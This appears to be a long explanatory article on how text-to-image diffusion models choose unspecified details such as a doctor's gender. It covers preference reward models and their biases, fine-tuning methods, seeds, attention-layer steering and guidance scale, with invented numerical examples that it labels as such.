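Training adjusts the network until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Equal scores mean either image is equally likely to be chosen. If people prefer A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Because the method uses only which image won, sharper detail and a prettier face raise the score in the same way if they win the same number of comparisons. It also gives an image the same score for every user, unlike the personal style profiles that some products build from a single user's choices.

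Developers can then train the image model to score well. In a common method called GRPO, the image model makes a group of images for a prompt and the reward model scores them. Each image's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of scores in the group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the spread means that even a small gap in scores can matter when the images are otherwise similar in quality.

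### How a small preference moves a default

Maximising the score alone would ruin the model, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the old version. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the solution:

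p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here x is an image, p_old and p_new are the probabilities of generating it before and after training, and β sets how strongly training ties the new model to the old one. Training multiplies each image's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the reward model scores all images alike, nothing changes. An image that the old model could never make stays impossible, however high its score.

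For an attribute, the formula takes a simple form. Suppose that every picture of a male doctor gets the score r_man and every picture of a female doctor gets r_woman. Then

new odds of a man = old odds × exp((r_man − r_woman) / β)

In the invented example, men made up 70% of the doctors, or odds of 2.33 to 1. If the reward model scores images of men 0.1 higher than images of women, and β is 0.2, the odds are multiplied by e^(0.1/0.2), or about 1.65. They become 3.85 to 1, so the share of men rises to just under 80%. The table shows what happens when the developer lowers β and leaves the reward model unchanged.

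| β (invented numbers, reward gap of 0.1) | Factor on the odds | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.7% |

The reward model's preference is equally slight in every row, but β determines whether it shifts the default a little or removes almost all the women. Developers generally choose β with image quality in mind. Preferences also compound. If soft window light is worth another 0.1 and β is 0.2, the odds of getting a man in window light rather than a woman without it rise by a factor of e, about 2.72. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single image with the highest score. This is the "Dirac delta" in the title of the paper by Liu and colleagues.

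In practice, training can narrow the output further than the formula suggests. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is calculated from images the current model makes. Once the model has almost stopped generating images of female doctors, hardly any appear in the samples, so the penalty can no longer correct the imbalance.

Tying the fine-tuned model to the original still helps. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its LAION aesthetic score. Two earlier methods without such a tie reached high scores, but their images became much less varied and matched the prompts less well. A method that kept the tie and gave less weight to the early denoising steps lost less variety and matched the prompts better than those two.

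### What reward models favour

The size and direction of the gap in the formula have to be measured. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and the LAION aesthetic score, along with CLIP and VQAScore, which both measure how well an image matches its prompt.

Part of their study used a method called ReNO, which searches for a better starting point for a single image:

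ε* = argmax R(G(ε, p), p)

G is the image model, p the prompt, ε the initial noise and R the reward score. The method makes an image, works out which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats, here 100 times. The image model stays frozen, so the next person to type the same prompt would still get the old default. The results therefore show the direction in which each score moves an image, but not how far fine-tuning would move a default. The three image models were one-step versions made by distillation, which can itself reduce variety.

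In one test, the prompts stated the person's gender, and in many cases race, and described something ordinary, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier judged each image for sexual content before and after the search. With PickScore, the share of images it flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The classifier flagged even "low" sexual content, but the same threshold applied to both sexes.

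Another test used prompts that named one of 15 occupations, such as doctor, but left out race and gender. The researchers first searched for noise that would produce, say, a Black woman from the doctor prompt, then optimised that noise to raise the reward score. They labelled each image by comparing it with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the images that had shown Black people were closest to the portraits of White people. For all groups other than White combined, the share of images relabelled as White was 89% with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Most images first labelled as White kept that label.

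These starting points were unusual, because the researchers had to search for them, and any change to the noise might return an image to the model's ordinary default. When the researchers ran the search in reverse, towards low scores, the images were more likely to keep their original classification. The direction of the reward therefore seems to matter, although some images returning to the default may add to the effect. The labels are also rough, because they rely on comparisons by CLIP, which has its own biases.

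The other half of the study examined the scores directly. Abdel Magid and colleagues took sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race and gender, and regressed the scores on race, gender and the combination of the two. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so the preference can't come from associating positive descriptions with White people. VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

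Gender affected scores most for occupations. On average, 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were job titles. The gaps tracked American employment statistics, with higher scores for men's faces in mostly male jobs and for women's in mostly female ones. But the models also scored men higher for a substantial number of jobs that women mostly do, and did not do the reverse for women. The gaps were smaller in pictures that showed a uniform or a workplace, which suggests that the scores depend on gender partly for lack of other clues to a person's job.

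This could plausibly explain a gap like the invented 0.1. If a model has learned from its data to show mostly male engineers, and the reward model also scores male engineers higher, preference training would strengthen that existing tendency.

### Attractive faces and leaderboards

A reward model may learn such preferences from the people who supplied the choices. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested one candidate, facial attractiveness. They analysed responses from 47 participants, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated each face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

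The key comparison used only the two real photographs in each set, so generator flaws couldn't affect the result. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other, even when asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

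The bias could affect leaderboards, which developers use to show that their models are good. On LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees images from two models and picks one. The site turns the picks into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate 10,000 contests. A set of generated faces that averaged 68 out of 100 for attractiveness finished about 124 Elo points ahead of a set of real photographs that averaged 34. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of that size means winning about 67% of the time.

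When the researchers paired more attractive photographs with less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller, at about 10 points instead of 34. The researchers chose these pairings to expose a weakness, so the 124 points aren't an estimate of the error in any real leaderboard. Still, a developer could gain on such a leaderboard by making people prettier. Of the 18 open-weight models on LMArena's list in August 2026, at least 10 had some form of preference training.

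Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned the same bias by editing 100 photographs of faces. They changed one of 40 attributes at a time, by varying amounts, and recorded how the scores changed. All the images had the caption "a photo of a face".

| Scoring model | What it learned from | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
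| HPSv2.1 | Choices between images | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Choices between images | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Choices between images | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Choices between images | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Choices between images | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetic score | Ratings of single images | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in its top five |
| CLIP | Images and captions | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in its top five |

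Editing one attribute can alter others, so a face made more "attractive" may also look younger or show fewer flaws. HPSv3's score still correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs, but less strongly, at 0.35. ImageReward's weaker bias may reflect its instructions, which stressed fidelity and the match to the prompt over personal taste. With more detailed captions, its correlation with attractiveness disappeared.

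These preferences carry over into generated images. When the researchers applied ReNO with HPSv2.1 to 300 images of faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Unlike Abdel Magid and colleagues, they also retrained generators. After they fine-tuned a face-only model on PickScore, it produced younger and more feminine faces from the same seeds. Many faces that a classifier had labelled as not White also became White.

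Optimizing images for a preference reward can override a direct request. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", one model's images had an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO, the average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 reward had also gone up, although it is supposed to take the prompt into account.

### Why the two studies find opposite gender shifts

The results on gender seem to conflict. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39% of the images of women into images of men, and that optimising for CLIP did so for more than 26%. Mannering and colleagues saw images of men turn into images of women, but they used HPSv2.1 and PickScore, and their table of correlations suggests that the choice of reward model matters. CLIP's scores rose as a face became more male and fell with makeup, lipstick and necklaces.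 ImageReward's scores rose with bushy eyebrows and fell with necklaces, while PickScore's rose with lipstick and arched eyebrows.

The prompts also differed, since asking for a pilot or a chief executive brings in the link between scores and employment, which asking for "a photo of a face" does not. The starting images also affected what each study could detect, because the occupation study deliberately began with many women in jobs for which the model might normally show men. No experiment has varied the reward model and the prompt separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

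Preference training can therefore make the people in images either more often male or more often female. If the invented reward model scored women 0.1 higher than men, instead of the reverse, the same β of 0.2 would lower the share of male doctors from 70% to about 59%. The shift towards youth and conventional good looks is more consistent across the scores and training methods that Mannering and colleagues tried.

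The researchers also tested a correction that subtracts from each score an amount based on the face's predicted attractiveness. The amount is chosen to weaken the link between score and attractiveness as much as possible while changing the scores as little as possible. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between predicted attractiveness and HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction needs a second model to predict attractiveness, and that model's standard comes from another group of people. The researchers did not train a generator with the corrected scores.

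### How much variety preference training removes

Faces are only one of the things that become more alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes "preference mode collapse", in which a model settles on a few high-scoring kinds of image. The paper's test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally between faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tone. The prompts explicitly specify different things, such as a dark or a black-and-white picture, so a low score means that the model can no longer vary its images even on request, which is worse than having a narrow default.

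They tested FLUX.1-dev, an openly available model, before and after training it on HPS-v2.1 with two existing methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and with their own, D²-Align. The last column gives the score on GenEval, which tests how well a model follows prompts.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Reward | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Range of styles | Range of tone | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
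| Before preference training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward, but it lost three-quarters of its range of styles and followed prompts less accurately.

Chen and colleagues developed D²-Align after observing that HPS-v2.1 overrates smooth, glossy pictures. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy image's score, bringing it closer to people's opinion of the image. With the image model frozen, they learn a direction in the reward model's representation of the prompt that has a similar effect, so they don't have to choose such words by hand. They then train the image model on the corrected score. The resulting model produced more varied images than the original on all four measures,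 including layout, and scored slightly higher for aesthetics. It did slightly worse on GenEval and achieved a lower raw reward than the other methods, though D²-Align is meant to give up some of that biased reward.

### Rewarding variety during training

Another approach changes the training rather than the reward model. Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT, makes twice as many candidate images as it needs for each prompt and trains on a group of similar ones, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate. It also adds random noise to the representation of the prompt and gives images a bonus for differing from the others in their group. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore. Recall measures how much of a reference range of images a model covers, and the untrained model scores 1.

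| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Reward (0 to 1) | Average difference between images | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.265 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.199 |
| GRPO with a tie to the old model | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.295 |
| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.297 |

GRPO halved the difference between images, and tying the model to the original restored only a little of it. DRIFT did much better on that measure and earned a far higher reward, but its recall was no better than with the ordinary tie. Its images differ more from one another but still leave out most of what the original model could produce. Because the bonus rewards any kind of difference, a developer can't assume that it will bring back female doctors rather than just vary the backgrounds. The extra candidates and comparisons also make training more expensive.

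Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward particular kinds of variety. The developer lists the values that should appear, such as men and women, and a classifier scores every image on each of them. Training then judges a set of k images together:

G = Σ_d max_i r_d(x_i)

For each value d, only the best example in the set counts, and G is the sum of these best scores. A second picture of a man adds almost nothing to a set that already has a clear one, whereas the first picture of a woman adds a lot. If each image plainly shows one value, and q_d is the chance that an image shows the value d, the average of G is

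Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

In the invented doctor example with sets of two, the sum is (1 − 0.3²) + (1 − 0.7²), or 1.42. An even split gives the maximum, 1.5. With sets of one, the sum is always 1, so a method that judges images one at a time doesn't favor any mix.

The researchers tested this on 200 occupation prompts held out of training, using five categories of perceived race. Their Fairness Score is 1 when the categories are equally common across all the images and 0 when only one appears. The score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, according to a classifier not used in training, and from 0.39 to 0.58 for FLUX.1-dev.

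With this method, scores for preference, aesthetics and match to the prompt held steady or rose slightly. However, two of those scores come from automated measures, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor, and Onoda and colleagues leave evaluation by people to future work. The method also needs a list of categories and a classifier for each, requires more candidate images as categories are added, and can't add a value that the model never produces. Training FLUX.1-dev on prompts about people in general didn't improve the gender balance for occupations, because the model produced one gender more often for the general prompts and the other more often for jobs. Training on occupation prompts did improve it.

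The Fairness Score also pools images from all the prompts, so a skew for one occupation can offset the opposite skew for another. After training, 19% of 16-image batches for a single prompt included all five racial categories, up from 9% before. If every category were equally likely in each image, 86% of batches would include all five.

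## How the network settles an unmentioned detail while denoising

A model learns a mix of possible doctors in training, but each run produces only one. In the invented example where 70% of doctors are men by default, a system that adds no randomness after the initial noise will produce a man from 70% of the possible starting noise arrays.

The system draws the noise in the same way for every prompt, so the noise itself doesn't favour men. The same thousand seeds can give mostly men for "a photo of a doctor" and mostly women for "a photo of a nurse". The prompt and the trained network determine the mix of possible images, and the seed selects one of them.

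### What a seed carries from prompt to prompt

For simpler attributes, a seed can push images in the same direction whatever the prompt. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) analyses about 46 million images, generated by running 22,512 prompts with the same 1,024 seeds on each of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. A classifier trained to identify which seed had produced an image was right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

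The classifier may rely on traces that people can't see, but some effects of the seed were visible. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, certain seeds kept producing greyscale images, and others added a border. In SDXL Turbo, some seeds often produced a white sky. The seed also affected where the main object appeared, how large it was and how far away it looked. This is probably because random noise is slightly brighter in some regions than in others, and the denoising steps preserve some of that pattern.

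The researchers also changed the seed partway through a run and saw no visible effect, which suggests that the starting array matters far more than any later randomness. But they used DDIM, a sampling method that in its standard form adds no noise during the run, so the test provides little evidence about methods that do.

Some layouts also make a prompt easier to satisfy. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and made 480 images with each of five seeds. The best seed produced the right number of objects in 41% of its images, and the worst in 28%. With new kinds of object, the gap widened, with 38% for the best seed and 18% for the worst. Some seeds tend to produce a four-part grid, which leaves room for four separate objects, while others crowd everything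 into a small area.

Both groups propose using only the better seeds, which would narrow the range of defaults. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* identifies 65 such seeds for Stable Diffusion 2.0, so a system limited to them could make at most 65 different images for any one prompt. The researchers chose the seeds partly by their HPS v2 scores. HPS v2 is one of the reward models that favour attractive faces, so this method could introduce some of that preference without any fine-tuning.

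Neither study measured perceived gender or age, so they give no evidence that some seeds tend to produce male doctors across many prompts. For a single prompt, though, the noise can determine who appears. Abdel Magid and colleagues used this to search for noise that would make a prompt for a doctor produce a picture of a Black woman.

### Two kinds of attention

Inside the network, the unfinished image is a grid of positions, each with a vector of numbers. These vectors are the network's activations, and they change from layer to layer. An attention layer updates each position with information from elsewhere:

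output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each position has a query (a row of Q), which the layer compares with a set of keys (K). The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the matching values (V). Dividing the results by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors, before applying softmax keeps the weights from becoming too extreme.

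In a cross-attention layer, the keys and values come from the prompt's tokens, so the word "doctor" can affect the part of the image where a figure is forming. In a self-attention layer, the keys and values come from the other positions in the image, so the region that will become the hair can affect the region that will become the mouth.

Zaleska and colleagues suspected that self-attention settles the attributes a prompt doesn't mention. They argue that if the prompt doesn't specify gender, cross-attention has no gender word to pass on. The noise may contain a faint hint of long hair in one place and of lipstick in another, and self-attention would combine such hints into one consistent person.

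### Finding the layers that separate men from women

Zaleska and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate images from general prompts such as "a photo of a person", and recorded the activations of every attention layer at every denoising step. A classifier then labelled each finished image, for instance as a man or a woman. Because the labels were assigned after the images were generated, they describe details the model produced without the prompt specifying them.

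Next, they trained a linear probe for each layer and step. A probe is a very simple classifier, which here takes the layer's average activation h and estimates

p(man) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If such a simple formula can predict the label, the activations at that point already separate future men from future women. Probes placed after self-attention layers were clearly more accurate than those placed after cross-attention layers, and the most accurate were near the middle of the network. In the earliest denoising steps, the probes did little better than guessing.

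A probe shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also intervened. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations that runs from "woman" to "man", and they moved the activations along it:

h′ = h + α w / ‖w‖

A positive α pushes the image towards a man, and a negative α pushes it towards a woman. The method was applied in two to four self-attention layers, starting after the first 15 steps, and left the model's weights unchanged.

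### How far steering evened out the results

The researchers measured the outcome by fairness discrepancy, or FD, which is the straight-line distance between the mix of groups in the images and a reference distribution. With two groups, an even split as the reference and a share p for one of them,

FD = √[(p − 0.5)² + (0.5 − p)²] = √2 × |p − 0.5|

They made 500 images per prompt, calculated FD for each prompt and averaged the results. For gender, FD fell from 0.564 to 0.087. Dividing by √2 gives distances of 0.40 and 0.06 from an even split, so a typical prompt went from roughly 90/10 to 56/44. FD alone doesn't indicate which gender was in the majority.

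The even mix came from choosing a direction at random for each batch of images, with equal chances for each group, and pushing the whole batch that way. The observed 56/44 split would result if every push towards a man worked and 88% of pushes towards a woman did. The model's own bias remained, and a user who received a single batch might still see four doctors of the same gender.

The table shows FD for each attribute, with lower numbers meaning a more even mix. It also compares steering with fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained selected layers on images made from specific prompts, such as "a face of a young doctor", but captioned with the general version, "a face of a doctor".

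| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender (2 groups) | Age (3 groups) | Race (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering, main result | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Steering after cross-attention, same blocks | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |

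Race improved much less than gender. If one group was the most common and the other three were equally common, an FD of 0.558 means that the most common group made up about 73% of the images, and 0.266 means about 48%. For age, the model produced so few old people that the researchers added prompts such as "a person with gray hair" to train the probe. The reference for age is also odd, because equal thirds would mean that a third of all doctors were under 20.

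Steering worked better after self-attention for all three attributes, which supports the hypothesis. The fine-tuning results support it only for gender. For age and race, fine-tuning the cross-attention layers helped more, and fine-tuning the self-attention layers made the age distribution slightly more uneven.

Zaleska and colleagues also argue that a model produces a man differently when the prompt doesn't ask for one. For images of men, probes identified whether the prompt was "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy on new images, compared with 50% for guessing. But the word "man" may leave a trace in the activations even if the rest of the process is the same. In the steering test, probes trained on specific prompts did about as well as probes trained on general ones, with an FD of 0.087 against 0.089, though the general ones changed the images less.

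All these figures depend on the FairFace classifier, which assigns every face one of two genders and one of four races. Its mistakes can make the mix look more even than it is. If it mislabelled 5% of men and 5% of women (an invented rate), a true split of 90/10 would appear as 86/14. Steering can also make faces easier to classify by exaggerating the features the classifier relies on. A method that gave every woman long hair and lipstick might score well while making the women more stereotyped.

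The approach works on other models. In FLUX, steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98% or, in the other direction, the share of men from 39% to 95%. For "a photo of the USA president", SDXL usually shows Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Steering the 20 best of its 70 self-attention layers towards Obama succeeded in 83 of 100 images, compared with 51 for 20 random layers. Random layers worked about half the time, which suggests that the choice is spread fairly widely across the layers, though some matter more than others.

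### What the prompt contributes

The words in a prompt can favour a gender without mentioning it. "Doctor" doesn't specify a gender, but its vector may still reflect the men pictured as doctors in the captioned photos used to train the text encoder. Since the noise doesn't depend on whether the prompt says "doctor" or "nurse", some such influence must come from the text, whatever self-attention does with it afterwards.

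Changing only the text vectors can also even out the gender mix. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) estimated the finished image at various points during denoising, compared it with descriptions such as "a female person", and adjusted the prompt's vectors to bring the two closer. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, with six professions and 100 images of each per run, FD for gender fell from 0.54 to 0.13, excluding images without a detectable face. The success of steering self-attention therefore doesn't prove that the default originates there.

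Text may have a larger role in newer systems that use a language model to process the prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) turned the internal text representation of occupation prompts back into words and checked them for signs of gender, race and similar attributes. The signs matched the generated image 64% of the time. In such cases, part of the default may exist before the first denoising step.

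Some newer networks, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, also process image and text positions in a joint attention layer, so self-attention and cross-attention are no longer clearly separate. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in these networks, the meaning of a prompt doesn't stay in the tokens that introduced it. So a map of the layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a poor guide to where current models settle a doctor's gender.

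### The order in which details become readable

A probe predicts a single attribute. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, from November 2026, introduces a more flexible tool, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle. This is a language model that receives activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and answers questions about the image that will result. For the prompt "capital letter a", for instance, the question might be "What colour is the letter?" and the correct answer might be "dark green".

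The researchers trained three versions of the oracle, for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step process, on about 2.5 million questions and answers. They tested these versions on 1,000 new images, with 3,000 questions about details the prompts had left out. At step 6, the oracle answered 66.6% correctly, while a vision model that saw a preview of the image decoded at the same step answered 43.5% correctly. Without any activations, the oracle could only guess, and it got about 36% right. Many details are therefore present in the activations while the preview is still blurry.

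Accuracy changed little between steps 6 and 21 for questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint, which suggests that the network settles these early. It rose much more for questions about textures, clothing, hair, colours and the exact identity of objects. Accuracy on material and colour rose mostly between steps 6 and 13, and accuracy on the number of objects rose mostly after step 13. For the doctor, the camera angle and the light's direction would probably be readable before the colour of the shirt. The study didn't report gender as a separate category.

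In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured how late in denoising a new word in the prompt could still change the image. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched partway through to "a realistic photo of an old person", and checked whether the finished image showed an old person. They repeated this with the switch at different steps, covering about 800 descriptions in five models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

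Style, weather, season, time of day and colour became fixed early in denoising, and age and gender around the middle. The timing also depended on context. For example, a horse appeared in a living room only if it was in the prompt unusually early. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that gender remains undecided for some time. A single adjustment near the start only lowered FD from 0.41 to 0.40, while repeated adjustments during denoising lowered it to 0.14.

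The two studies measured different things, so their findings on colour may not conflict, even though the oracle reads colour better at later steps and Sammani and colleagues found that it is fixed early. A correct answer from the oracle shows that information about a detail is already there, but a new prompt might still change that detail. The oracle may also miss information that is there, so a shirt could be irreversibly blue at step 6 even if the oracle gets its colour wrong.

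### From reading a detail to causing it

Activations can also predict a detail without producing it. A probe might predict that the image will show a woman from signs of a soft background, which often accompanies women in the training data. Changing that signal would then alter the background but not the person. The only way to rule this out is to change the activations and see whether the person changes.

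The oracle's developers tried two approaches. In the first, they trained a small add-on to the image model so that the oracle would give a chosen answer, such as "pencil" when asked about the medium, at step 6. They did this for eight attributes of style, tone, lighting and weather, using prompts that didn't mention them. When they allowed only small changes to the image, the attribute appeared in 41% of images, compared with 17% for Concept Sliders, an established method.

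In the second, they made pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. They used the oracle to rank 1,375 parts of the network by their apparent effect on that attribute, then copied the output of the top-ranked parts from one run into the other. Copying the top 32 parts changed the attribute in 86% of cases, compared with 12.5% for 32 random parts, so the ranking evidently identifies parts that help determine the attribute.

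This second test used attributes named in the prompt. If Zaleska and colleagues are right that requested and unrequested details arise differently, the parts of the network that make a door blue on request may not be the ones that determine its colour when the prompt doesn't mention it. Neither test covered a person's gender, age or race. The oracle has been trained on only one image model. Its answers were judged by language models, although two different judges agreed more than 90% of the time.

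### Prompts with almost no usable information

The most underspecified prompts are those the system can't interpret at all, such as an invented name, a misspelt word or a word from a language it has barely learned. The system still returns an image. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what Midjourney produces in such cases. They define "default images" as images that look alike although their prompts are unrelated, which is a narrower idea than a default for a single attribute.

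The researchers began with 130 prompts, including made-up names, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog, and made four images for each with Midjourney 6.1. Ten kinds of image kept recurring, including a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat. The Tagalog words for child, dog and fire produced overlapping sets of these images, though any Tagalog speaker would easily tell the three words apart.

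The researchers used the same seed for every prompt, which probably explains part of the resemblance, because the seed strongly affects layout and colour. With other seeds, the same prompts gave different images that shared some of the motifs. Adding a style such as cubism changed the look but kept the motif. In a longer prompt, the familiar words determined the content, and the default image usually disappeared.

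To see whether this happens in ordinary use, they collected Midjourney images posted in public chat channels between July 2022 and March 2025. They kept only prompts of up to 25 characters, which left 189,432 prompts and 757,728 images. Software grouped images that looked alike, then discarded any group whose prompts had a word in common or similar meanings. The remaining 4,715 groups contained 36,243 images, just under 5% of those with short prompts. Typical subjects were portraits, towns on floating islands and a person climbing an endless staircase.

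The 5% figure applies to short prompts and the researchers' similarity thresholds, so it isn't the rate for Midjourney as a whole. Some groups may be coincidences, since a collection this large will contain unrelated prompts whose images happen to match. None of the ten images from the first experiment turned up in the collection, which fits the idea that they depended heavily on the one seed.

People don't always notice when a word has had no effect. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 participants a prompt that asked for a raven on a woman's head, with an image made using the nonsense word "Greagoft" in place of the raven. The image vaguely suggested a raven, and participants rated their satisfaction with it at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.6 for an image that matched its prompt and 2.4 for an obvious default image.

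The researchers think that default images appear when a prompt falls outside what the model learned in training. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because Midjourney doesn't disclose its training data. They checked their prompts against a public search tool for LAION, which may differ greatly from Midjourney's data. They also couldn't tell whether Midjourney rewrites prompts or adjusts sampling to make results more varied, and either could produce recurring motifs.

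If a prompt carried no information, a model that reproduced its training data would return a random sample of it, including shoes, car parts and screenshots. Getting women with birds on their heads instead suggests that something has narrowed the range. The cause could be fine-tuning for attractive pictures, a text encoder that gives all unfamiliar words similar vectors, or a language model that rewrites "Greagoft" as a description of a fantasy portrait before the image model receives it. Midjourney gives researchers only the prompt and the finished image to work with. If they could download the model, they could compare the text vectors directly and run the same words before and after fine-tuning.

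## How sampling settings change the mix of images

What a trained network draws by default depends partly on the sampler, the procedure that runs the denoising steps, and on its settings. Changing these can change the share of men among the doctors it draws, even with the same weights and prompt. The main settings are the guidance scale, the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise the sampler adds along the way. Developers usually choose them for speed and image quality.

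### Two predictions and a push

Most diffusion systems use classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021 to make images match their prompts more closely. During training, developers replace some captions with an empty one, so the network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. At each denoising step, the sampler makes both estimates and combines them:

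guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with w = 1 the sampler uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Above 1, it pushes the image further along the difference between the two. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the default as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. (This is a different team from the Kim, Kim and Baik who adjusted the prompt's vectors.)

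Papers start the scale at different points. Some count only the extra push, so 0 means ordinary sampling with the prompt. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) calls this version s, which equals w − 1, so a scale of 7.5 becomes 6.5. Other papers use w for either version, so a number copied from one paper to another can be off by one.

A higher scale often makes images less varied and their colours too saturated, according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026). Most automatic quality measures nevertheless give higher scores to images made at large scales, according to *Guidance Matters* (2026). A developer who tunes a system by those measures therefore has a reason to set the scale w high, regardless of how that affects the mix of people.

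### The effect on a default, in theory

The noise estimate indicates, up to a scaling factor, which small change would make a noisy image more probable. The difference between the two estimates indicates which change would make the prompt fit the image better. If the sampler applied this push perfectly, its images would follow

p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^w

where x is an image, c is the prompt, p(x) is the probability of the image when there is no prompt, and p(c | x) is the probability of the prompt given the image. If the prompt fits every picture of a man equally well, and every picture of a woman equally well, this becomes a rule about odds:

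odds at scale w = odds without a prompt × (factor by which the prompt favours men)^w

In the invented example, selective captions gave odds of 2.38 to 1 in favour of a male doctor, and preference training multiplied them by 1.65, giving about 3.92 to 1, or 80% men. If men and women are equally common when there is no prompt, the whole factor of 3.92 comes from the prompt, and guidance raises it to the power w.

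| Guidance scale w (invented numbers) | Odds of a man | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompt ignored) | 1 | 50% |
| 1 (no extra push) | 3.92 | 80% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 94% |
| 3 | 60 | 98% |
| 7.5 | 28,000 | 99.996% |

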